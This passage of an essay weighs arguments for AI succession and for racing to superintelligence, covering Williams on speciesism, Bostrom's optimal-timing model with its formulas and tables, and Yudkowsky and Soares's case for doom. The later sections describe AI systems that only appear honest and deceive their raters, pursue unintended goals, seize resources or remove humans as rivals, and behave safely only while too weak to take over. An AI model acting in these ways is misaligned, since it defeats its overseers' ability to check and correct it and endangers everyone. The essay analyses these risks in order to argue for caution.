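Other defenders of humanity reject the charge. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams agrees that human beings have no special importance to the cosmos, but he thinks they have no special unimportance to it either, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter or fail to matter. His argument implies that Sutton's listeners could not do what Sutton asked, which was to take the point of view of the universe before deciding how to feel about succession.

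People who put humans first can say that humans are "more important to us", which is hardly surprising, without claiming that they are more important in absolute terms. Williams also thinks that the parallel with racism fails. When racists had to justify themselves, they appealed to false claims about intelligence or character. We don't rely on claims like these to justify putting humans first. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational or self-aware they are. Philosophers such as Singer would base moral status on traits like self-awareness, and Williams asks why those traits should count while being human doesn't. It doesn't help to answer that we value the traits, because we value human beings too. If the answer is that the traits are simply better, he thinks it tacitly appeals again to the universe's point of view.

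Williams then criticises a device that many utilitarians use, an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering impartially and wants as little of it as possible. He argues that anyone who took in all the suffering on Earth, even for a few seconds, would find it an "unendurable nightmare", and that if we acted on what the observer learned, we would annihilate the planet.

In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams and quotes Singer's answer that the observer need not care only about suffering. Singer has always counted pleasures and satisfactions too, and he thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who weighed both to want the world destroyed. Grau replies that a sane and decent observer might find the suffering unbearable however much joy came with it.

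Singer has the stronger argument here. How much a mind can bear to experience is a poor measure of whether the lives it observes are worth living. A nurse who felt the pain of every patient in her hospital at once would go mad, but that wouldn't show that the patients would be better off dead.

Williams's more basic point still holds, because a device for adding up interests can't show that we must follow its results. But the point has limited force. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, points out that people can criticise human privilege from a human point of view, without appealing to a cosmic one. A person may conclude from her own values that she cares about other people for their capacity for joy and love, and that a machine with more of it would matter more to her. Williams's reply that the universe doesn't support her view applies equally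 to his own. The notes also raise the question of which group loyalties are acceptable, since a nationalist can also say that his nation is "more important to us".

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu makes the same point. According to Grau, he thinks species membership is arbitrary, and imagines our discovering that half of humanity is made of silicon rather than carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much. Grau accepts this but says it refutes only a loyalty to human biochemistry. In his view, people ordinarily use "human being" to mean one of the kind we live among, and our silicon neighbours would be human in that sense. This is a good reply, but it may not exclude machines permanently, because artificial people who had grown up in our families and shared our lives might come to belong to "us" as well.

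Intelligent machines also complicate another part of Williams's case. He says that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, because they can't argue back, whereas a white man who thought this was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced. An intelligent machine could argue back. Williams saw that visitors from space would raise this difficulty, and he imagined benevolent, reasonable aliens who know how to run a peaceful society and offer to rid us of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans would collaborate on principle and others would resist. He then supposes that the aliens, knowing our history, conclude that things will never improve here until we are removed. People who have renounced every loyalty to their own kind could find it hard to refuse. Williams writes that the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

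A successionist who asserts a duty has to show that people who put humanity first are making a moral mistake. Williams shows that loyalty to one's species can be a coherent ethical commitment, which people needn't give up just because no neutral authority supports it. This doesn't prove that the loyalty is right, but it is enough to defeat the claim that we owe the universe a duty. It only weakens an argument that starts from values people already hold, such as concern for the well-being of whoever comes next.

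Our position is also easier than the one Williams imagined. His aliens had already arrived and could make demands on us, while superintelligent machines will have interests only if somebody builds them.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher and AI ethicist at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the idea that machines could be morally better than humans. She argued in an interview with Vox that morality grows out of a particular form of existence. Humans are social animals who are easily hurt and depend on each other, and our virtues make sense because we live this way. Courage, for example, matters to creatures that can be injured, and forgiveness to creatures that have to go on living together. In her view, people who expect a completely different kind of being to excel at a pure, universal morality misunderstand what morality is.

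If Vallor is right, nobody can justify handing the future over to machines on the ground that they would be better at *our* morality. But Shiller could drop the claim that his creatures would be wiser or kinder and still argue for a handover because they would be happier. A dog's happiness matters even though the dog has no share in our moral life. Vallor's view also leaves room for machines that are vulnerable and depend on each other, and Shiller's designers could make them that way.

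### Favouring one's own lineage

The critic in the 2026 forum exchange took a position close to Williams's but put it more bluntly. The critic argued that people may, and even should, defend their own part of the universe and may pursue goals simply because the goals are theirs. A family line, on this view, is entitled to continue even if someone has supposedly proved that something else would be better. The critic compared successionists to a man who meets you in a forest and offers to replace it with plastic plants that are better than real ones on every quality you can list. You could refuse the offer without being able to say exactly what the list left out.

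Several commenters were unconvinced. One thought the plastic made the argument too easy, and described a forest he would like, with trees the size of redwoods, high walkways and no mosquitoes. He would be delighted if it existed somewhere, but wouldn't want it to replace every other forest. He also imagined somebody fifty years from now who knows a compassionate and poetic AI well and prefers to leave it behind instead of having children. That person would be acting on ordinary affection, not an abstract theory of value. Another commenter felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to machines of that period, since neither would share his present values.

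The sharpest objection was that if people may pursue their goals without justifying them, AI company founders may build superintelligence to pursue theirs, and the superintelligence may take everything to pursue its own. A ban on aggression might not prevent this, because machines could acquire the world through a long series of legal purchases.

The objection is right that "because it's mine" can't settle a conflict between two parties who both say it, but the two uses of the permission aren't equal here. A woman who refuses to sell her land to a developer keeps what she has, while a developer who floods the valley takes something from everyone who lives there. Declining to build a successor takes nothing from it, because it doesn't exist, whereas building one without asking could deprive other people of their safety and their say in the future. Partiality towards one's own descendants can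 therefore justify refusing to build a successor without also justifying the founders.

This defeats the claim that we have a duty to create successors, at least for people who care about their own lineage and would have to give it up. It doesn't apply to the commenter who feels no such attachment, though he would still have to respect the claims of those who do. Nor would it excuse cruelty to artificial minds once they existed. Their interests would count, and their creators would owe them decent treatment and perhaps some, but not all, of the Earth's resources.

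## The argument that delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen thinks that slowing AI will cause human deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His argument for hurrying doesn't depend on the moral worth of machines.

He relies on a factual premise, that AI would save people who would otherwise die, and a moral premise, that failing to save people is as bad as killing them. Someone can accept that AI would save millions of lives without thinking that cautious people are murderers.

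### Whether delay is murder

If failing to save people were the same as killing them, nearly everyone would be guilty of killing. A family that goes on holiday instead of giving the money to a malaria charity may have let a child die, but nobody would charge them with murder.

Andreessen has a better case than this, because people who slow AI down stop others from helping. Blocking an ambulance is worse than not calling one, but the reason for blocking it matters. Suppose a lifeguard can reach a drowning swimmer only by driving a speedboat through a crowd of bathers, and somebody takes away his keys. The swimmer may die, but whoever took the keys isn't a murderer, and whether taking them was right depends on how many bathers the boat would probably have hit. Drug regulators face a similar choice when they hold back a promising medicine until the trials are over.

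The moral premise also counts against haste. If a company launches a system that has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 82 million, more than die from all causes in a year. Anyone who calls delaying a cure murder should find it at least as bad to risk people's lives without their consent.

Andreessen's argument would be nearly as strong without the word "murder." If a delay would cause tens of millions of deaths and benefit nobody, that would be a very strong reason to hurry. So the argument depends mostly on how many deaths a delay would cause and how many it might prevent.

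### The break-even calculation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is 0.76 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive. Even if superintelligence ended death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would therefore cost the lives of at most 0.76 percent of us, while extinction would cost all of our lives. On a plain count of lives, a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than

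share of deaths prevented × 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion

If superintelligence would prevent every death, waiting a year would be worth it if the delay cut the risk by more than 0.76 percentage points, as a drop from 10 percent to 9 percent would. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of deaths, the delay would only have to cut the risk by more than 0.076 points.

The uncertainty depends little on the number of deaths or the size of the population, since with 8.3 billion people the first answer would be 0.75. It depends far more on the share of deaths prevented. Many people die of tuberculosis and other treatable diseases because they are too poor to get treatment. A machine that only discovered new drugs wouldn't save them, though one that also made everybody rich might. Governments could also hold back the most general systems while letting researchers use specialised AI to look for drugs.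 The only lives lost to the delay would then be those that nothing short of superintelligence could have saved.

Postponing the launch by a year adds another year of deaths even if new medicines take ten years to test and distribute, because patients will die during those ten years whenever the launch happens. Delay causes fewer expected deaths when the risk of disaster is high, since nobody would be cured if the launch killed everyone. With a 20 percent chance of that outcome, the break-even point falls from 0.76 to about 0.6 percentage points.

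Counting years of life instead of lives can make the case for hurrying much weaker. Most people who die are old, so suppose that preventing a death adds ten years on average, while extinction takes 40 years from the average person. The break-even point then falls to 0.19 points, and the case for hurrying is about a quarter as strong.

But a superintelligence might also stop ageing. Bostrom supposes that people would then live another 1,400 years on average. Anyone who died during a delay would lose those years, and extinction would take them from everyone else too. The longer lives increase both losses by the same proportion, so the break-even point goes back to 0.76.

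| What superintelligence would do | Cost of a year's delay | Cost of extinction | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent all deaths (counting lives) | 62 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.76 points |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths (counting lives) | 6.2 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.076 points |
| Add 10 years for each person who would have died | 620 million years | 328 billion years | 0.19 points |
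| Stop ageing, giving everyone 1,400 years | 87 billion years | 11,480 billion years | 0.76 points |

On all four counts, waiting a year is worth it if that cuts the risk by a percentage point. Andreessen's conclusion could still be right if the risk is already tiny, or if a slowdown would barely reduce it. But he would have to argue for one of these, and the number of people dying isn't evidence for either.

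### Why Bostrom put safety before speed in 2003

The calculation so far leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, included them and found a far larger loss from delay. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might use the energy of each star to run computers performing 10^42 operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so together the computers could support about 10^38 simulated people at once. If each lived for about a century, then every century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of 10^38 potential lives, or roughly 10^29 a second.

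Readers who doubt that simulated people are possible can use Bostrom's lower estimate, which counts only biological humans. Assuming 10 billion of them could live around an average star, he estimates that each second of delay prevents more than 10 trillion potential lives, far more than the two deaths that occur every second.

Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, though he grants that the lives lost to delay seem at first to be an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying settlement by years or decades would waste only a minute fraction of the available resources, while extinction would waste all of them. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For example, if the resources last a billion years and we lose them at a steady rate,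 a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 percent of the total.

Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants the greatest sum of well-being should prioritise minimising existential risk. The same reasoning applies to people who want to hurry so that happy machines can exist, since a disaster could prevent that too. A successionist could still deny that a takeover by flourishing machines would be a disaster, because Bostrom defines existential risks as threats to intelligent life that began on Earth, and the machines might count as such life.

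Near the end of the paper, Bostrom considers people who hold a person-affecting view and so don't count the loss of potential future people. He thinks they should care much more about speed, because those alive now can enjoy the benefits of advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, a problem he returned to 23 years later.

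### Bostrom's surgery comparison

Critics of the AI race often compare it to Russian roulette. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom compares it to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He counts only people who exist now, and sets aside digital minds and other exotic matters. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it everyone would have the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average.

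He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent. Both limits are far higher than the break-even figures above because they assume the alternative is never launching at all. Someone with no other chance at a cure should accept a very high risk, but most people who want to slow AI down would allow a launch later, when it is safer.

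Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. Each year of safety work cuts the remaining risk by some fraction, so that at 10 percent a year a 20 percent risk becomes 18 percent and then 16.2 percent. In the meantime people go on dying. The best time to wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

- p is the risk if we launch today.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, equal to −ln(1 − g) if the risk falls by a fraction g each year.
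- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

If the logarithm is negative, the best plan is to launch at once. The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The wait of 31.4 years replaces a misprint that a reader found in the original.

| Yearly cut in remaining risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
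|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

People should wait longest when safety work makes slow but useful progress. If progress is very fast, they soon finish the most useful part, and if there is none, they die waiting for no benefit. That is why the recommendation in the top row is to launch even with a 95 percent chance of killing everyone.

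### The death rate in the model

Bostrom's formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years but implies that 2.5 percent of people, about 200 million, would die in the first year. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is about 62 million. The formula is off because people mostly die late in life, rather than at a constant rate.

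This matters a great deal in the middle of the table. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, launching now gives people an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. If they wait a year and 2.5 percent of them die, the survivors face an 18 percent risk. The average is then 0.975 × 0.82 × 1,400, plus the year they have just lived, or about 1,120 again, so waiting makes almost no difference. But if only 0.76 percent die during that year, the average is about 1,140, so waiting adds 20 years.

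Using 0.76 percent instead of 2.5 percent in the formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the people alive today will age and their death rate will rise, but even a death rate of 1 percent gives a best wait of more than eight years. With a 5 percent risk and the same rate of progress, launching now is still best, so the correction doesn't always favour delay.

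The average also hides a conflict between old and young. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or miserable have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch. But a healthy 22-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, so she could wait a decade with very little risk of dying.

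### Adjustments to the model

Bostrom tries several changes to his assumptions. If people care 3 percent less about each further year into the future, the best wait in the 20 percent example rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, so he also lets each extra year count for a little less than the one before. With all three changes, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21 percent.

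A more elaborate version separates the time before developers have a system ready to launch from the time they then spend studying it. Bostrom assumes that safety research will go much faster once they can test the actual system, cutting the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and later 2 percent a year. Under these assumptions, the best policy is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before launching it.

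This partly supports accelerationists. If such a system were five years away and the initial risk were 20 percent, the best plan would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. But the advice to hurry depends on Bostrom's assumption that researchers learn much more from a finished system than from the weaker ones before it. The plan also requires developers to keep the system contained while they study it, and to resist launching it while rivals catch up. Bostrom says any lead the front-runner has now is only a few months.

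Bostrom warns that attempts to pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects or push the work into less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to work on safety, because that pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and they are strongest against a long global ban. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

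### Objections to the surgery comparison

Much of the published criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared in the comments on the version Bostrom posted to LessWrong. Jan Kulveit, the critic of successionism, objected that ordinary people want more than a long and healthy life, and that the calculation leaves out wishes such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that love for one's parents is a reason to hurry, just as love for one's children is a reason to wait. He also said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and was working out what follows from one part of a more complicated morality.

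Kulveit also objected that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison still fails because a heart patient risks only his own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence risks the lives of eight billion people, many of whom would refuse.

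Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim hope of immortality. If a medieval alchemist had made a potion with a 95 percent chance of killing everyone and a 5 percent chance of giving them 1,400 years each, the average of 70 years would have been better than the few decades they could expect. By Bostrom's first test they should have drunk it, and we would almost certainly never have been born. A consistent believer in the person-affecting view can say that this would have been no loss to us. Most people will probably conclude that the test leaves out something important.

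Another commenter defended Bostrom by pointing to falling birth rates and rising carbon emissions as signs that people care little about the distant future. They also cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which participants didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

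Other readers questioned the model's list of outcomes. One said superintelligence might lead to something worse than everyone dying, such as a few powerful people keeping the rest in permanent servitude. The model omits such outcomes, so it may make launching look too attractive. Bostrom notes an error in the other direction, since a misaligned superintelligence might spare some or all of us.

Another complaint was that Bostrom models safety research in detail but never estimates the chance that medicine will defeat ageing without superintelligence. He agrees that such a medical advance would change the answer. If scientists were about to cut age-related decline by 90 percent, he writes, people could wait 50 years for a safer launch with no more risk of dying than they now face in under ten years. Someone who wants to save lives could therefore both fund research on ageing and support a slower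 approach to AI.

Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) headed his summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The line below mentioned that slowing down at the very end might make sense. A reader who saw only the heading would have missed both the late pause and the paper's decision to ignore future generations.

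### Future generations and the pace of safety work

Bostrom's two papers are consistent with each other because they count different people. On the total view in the 2003 paper, which also counts future people, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years, so a one-year delay is justified if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a point. If only people alive today count, the year has to cut the risk by up to 0.76 points. When a year of safety work would cut the risk by two points, both views favour waiting. When it would achieve nothing, neither view gives a reason to wait, though a total utilitarian might have a reason never to launch. The two views disagree in cases between these, such as when a 5 percent risk would fall by half a point in the first year.

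People can reach a more cautious answer without adopting the total view. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the 20 percent example, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and those who waited could still expect about 1,000 years of life. When the reader assumed people would give up half, every wait in the original table became at least 28 years. Most parents make sacrifices for their children, so giving up a tenth of a very long life for posterity doesn't seem much to ask.

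The pace of safety work is harder to settle. Bostrom's percentages are assumptions he chose to see what would follow from them. A pause could achieve much less if companies spent it building better chips, so people who want one need a plan for using it well. Anyone who claims a duty to hurry needs evidence that further safety work would achieve little.

Other dangers also limit how long it makes sense to wait, even for someone who cares about the distant future. Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and similar threats have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove that danger. A total utilitarian should then stop waiting once another year of safety work would cut the risk from AI by less than about 0.1 percentage points. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the two kinds of danger in this way. Binder was surprised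 by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. If the people who control a launch are growing old and care little about posterity, they may judge it safe enough years before most other people would.

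## The argument from human survival, and the replies

The best course of action in Bostrom's model depends heavily on how dangerous superintelligence would be if launched today. He only assumed figures for that danger. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that the real figure is close to 100 percent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, and Nate Soares is its president. They think that if anybody builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI, its makers couldn't choose its goals, it would take what humans need to live, and nobody would get a second try. In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a sceptical but respectful review, Konstantinou reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5 percent and Soares puts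 it above 95 percent. In surveys, the median AI researcher puts it at 5 or 10 percent.

### Why makers may not get the goals they train for

Engineers don't write a modern AI's goals into its code. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they begin with billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how the system turns a question into an answer. A program then adjusts each weight slightly, depending on whether it made the right answer more or less likely, and repeats this billions of times. The resulting system works, but nobody can tell from its weights what it will pursue.

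Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Our ancestors survived better if they found energy-rich food, but natural selection gave them only a taste for sweetness, which at the time led them to such food. Now that people control their surroundings, they make sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, a company might reward an AI whenever its users express approval, and a much more powerful version might find that it could get the most approval by drugging them.

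MIRI's *The Problem* distinguishes picking a safe goal (outer alignment) from getting a chosen goal into the system (inner alignment). MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because the choice of goal matters only if developers can reliably install the one they choose.

The comparison with evolution has a weakness. Natural selection couldn't have made humans care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently no human had the concept. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that AI systems will plausibly have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness much earlier, so those concepts are more likely to shape their motives. Konstantinou also objects that training doesn't pick a preference at random, even if most possible preferences would be bad for us.

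These objections show that training could succeed, but not that it will. A highly rated system may aim to be honest, or only to look honest to its raters. Both aims produce the same answers as long as the raters can check them. On problems the raters don't understand, a system that only aims to look honest may start to deceive them.

### Orthogonality and Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky once held nearly the opposite view. In 1998, as a teenager, he wrote, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity," in a passage that Konstantinou quotes. By the Singularity he meant the point when machines smarter than us start changing the world faster than we can follow. He admitted he didn't know whether it would improve people or take them apart for spare atoms, but he sided with the machines either way. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, to bring the Singularity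 about.

In autobiographical posts from 2008, he recalled assuming that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it, so that siding with the machines would mean doing the right thing. He gave up this assumption in the early 2000s and came to believe that a superintelligence would kill everyone unless somebody solved alignment first.

He now rejects his earlier assumption because of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently. A highly intelligent mind could therefore have almost any goal. In *Orthogonality*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a man who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed his family. He can work out how to make them cheaply, and he'll keep going even though cubes are boring. A mind whose only aim was to make cubes could do all the same reasoning. If it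 were smart enough, it would know what people call good and could get full marks in an ethics exam, but that knowledge wouldn't guide its actions.

The thesis is only that such a mind is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one, so the argument for doom also depends on the claim that training produces unintended goals.

Successionists who expect intelligence to bring goodness are risking everyone's life on a disputed theory of motivation. Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood a moral truth would feel moved to act on it. If they are right, a superintelligence might become good as it came to understand morality. But con artists understand honesty well enough to fake it, and plenty of people knowingly do wrong, though this doesn't prove anything about far greater minds.

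### Why a machine with other goals would take what we need

MIRI argues that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to interfere. The chess program Stockfish captures pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates its opponent. A superintelligence could likewise use up the land, water and sunlight that people live on. It might also remove humans as potential rivals, since we could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Or its factories might make the Earth too hot for us.

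One hopeful reply is that machines would rather trade with us. The economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But his result assumes that each side keeps what it owns. Suppose a field can either feed a worker who makes $50 worth of goods a day or hold solar panels that power machines making $5,000 worth. The machines' owner could gain from trading with the worker, but would gain far more by taking the field. MIRI points out that people didn't keep trading with horses after the car arrived.

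Konstantinou thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI that seeks some power as one that seeks all of it. He gives the example of wanting to cross the street. Conquering the city might make that slightly easier, but he has no urge to conquer it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also say that the argument about power-seeking holds only under certain assumptions.

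How many resources a machine would use depends largely on whether its goal has a limit. A machine whose goal is to make one cup of coffee can stop when it has made it, but one whose goal is to make as many titanium cubes as possible can always use more titanium. Developers could try to build only systems with limited goals, but if MIRI is right about training, they can't be sure of succeeding. A system with a hundred limited goals and one unlimited one would still have a use for the whole planet.

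### Whether there would be a second attempt

Most engineers learn from failure, but a failed superintelligence might leave no one alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *A Closer Look at Before and After* on their book's website, imagine making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of your country. You could test him first as mock dictator of your town, but this would tell you little, because the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the real job. Similarly, developers can test an AI only while it is too weak to take over, and then have to hope that it behaves the same way once it is strong enough to.

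Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this with the Mars Observer, a space probe that cost $813 million. Its controllers lost contact after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapours had probably leaked into the pipes during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had tested plenty of hardware on the ground, but they couldn't reproduce 11 months in space or send anyone up to repair the probe.

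Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects experiments on weaker systems to teach us a great deal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that developers can learn from failures that don't kill everyone. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, one defender of Yudkowsky replies that developers can learn something, but what matters is whether they learn enough. The French learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, but Germany still defeated them.

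How much developers can learn depends partly on how large the jump to superintelligence is. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests smaller steps. People would align an AI about as capable as themselves, and that AI would build a slightly more capable successor that can still be trusted. If each handover preserves the right goals 99 percent of the time, all 20 handovers in a row succeed about 82 percent of the time. At 95 percent each, the chance falls to 36 percent. Later systems might repair earlier mistakes or hide them.

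The argument for doom is less certain than its proponents think, because all three parts have to hold. If the first part has an 80 percent chance of holding, and each later part has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a 51 percent chance. That is still an enormous risk. In Bostrom's model, when the risk was about 50 percent, the best choice was to wait for years unless safety work was making almost no progress.

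### Why successionists should worry too

Even someone who doesn't mind humans being replaced has to ask what would replace them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Losing the Future* that a superintelligence would probably leave nothing of value behind. They guess that the chance it would care about consciousness is significantly less than 50 percent, and that the chance it would care about happy experiences is lower.

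Their reason is that the chess computer Deep Blue played brilliantly without pleasure or pain, and they suspect that a superintelligence could do without them too. If it started out unconscious, it would have no reason to make itself conscious. If it started out conscious, it might remove its consciousness to save resources. They admit that this is a guess, as was the e/acc founders' assurance that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" machines. But the uncertainty is a reason for caution, because if the machines felt nothing, surviving humans might be able to find and fix the mistake.

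A machine that did value happiness could also disappoint most successionists. It might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each having the same experience forever. A strict believer in the total view might have to welcome this, but Yudkowsky and Soares call it a tragedy.

People on opposite sides of this dispute may disagree less about values than about what the machines would be like. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that he at first saw an unbridgeable gap in values between Page and Musk, but can imagine stories that would put him on either side. In his optimistic story, future AIs are a lot like humans, only smarter.

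### Torres's charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky says much the same about himself. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, but feared that the organism wouldn't be better. He told Daniel Faggella that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, but added that we don't face that choice.

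Émile Torres collects these remarks in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares hide from readers that they want someone to build superintelligence as soon as it is safe, and that they expect posthumans to take over from us afterwards. On this reading, they fear only final extinction, which leaves no successors, and would accept a terminal extinction that left some. Humans would then disappear whether alignment failed or succeeded.

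Torres is right about much of this. A 2024 MIRI report says it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems. But the authors conceal less than Torres suggests. MIRI openly asks for a halt "until ASI can be made alignable" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), and their book's website says they don't much mind whether our descendants have two eyes or five. They also aren't in a hurry, since MIRI says solving alignment could take several generations of researchers.

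Yudkowsky's values don't affect whether his argument about risk is sound, either. Torres agrees with him that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though Torres doubts that anyone is close to building one. Unlike Yudkowsky, Torres wants a permanent ban, arguing that no one could keep a machine safe forever while it keeps rewriting itself. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Torres quotes, likens such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is too strong, because no known law rules out lasting safety the way the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion. But people who join Yudkowsky's campaign because they love humanity as it is should know that he might one day want to lift the ban they helped win.

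### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans could also lose control slowly, without any machine seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without people. Companies pay workers because they need labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content. If AI did these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve people, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

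Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on workers and 20 percent from AI companies, and some years later the shares are reversed. The finance minister would no longer fear a general strike, but would fear the AI companies threatening to leave. The companies could also spend profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, and on AI-made media that persuades voters to accept those laws. People could still vote, but would find it harder to do so in their own interest.

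A techno-optimist could point to pensioners, who do little paid work but keep their votes and incomes, much as Moravec expected all of humanity to do. But today's pensioners live in countries that depend on other humans, including police officers and soldiers who have parents of their own. Owning shares might not be enough protection either. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, points out that capital would stay meaningful only if many independent AIs kept trading peacefully under human governments, laws and property rights.

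Nobody knows how fast this would happen, or whether people would notice in time to pass laws against it. A slow decline leaves more room for correction than a sudden takeover. But it is a harder problem for Andreessen, because it could happen even if AI stays under human control, as he expects.

### Imposing a risk without consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, signed it.

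The demand for public support doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's high estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks superintelligence has only a 2 percent chance of killing everyone can still object to a few companies taking that risk for the other eight billion of us, particularly when nobody could reverse the result or compensate for it.

We can't require everyone's consent to every risk, though. Any aeroplane could crash on somebody who never agreed to its flight. We accept this because the risk is tiny, nearly everyone benefits from air travel, and governments that answer to voters set the rules. A company building superintelligence might claim that everyone would benefit, but by most researchers' estimates the risk isn't tiny, and no public body has approved it.

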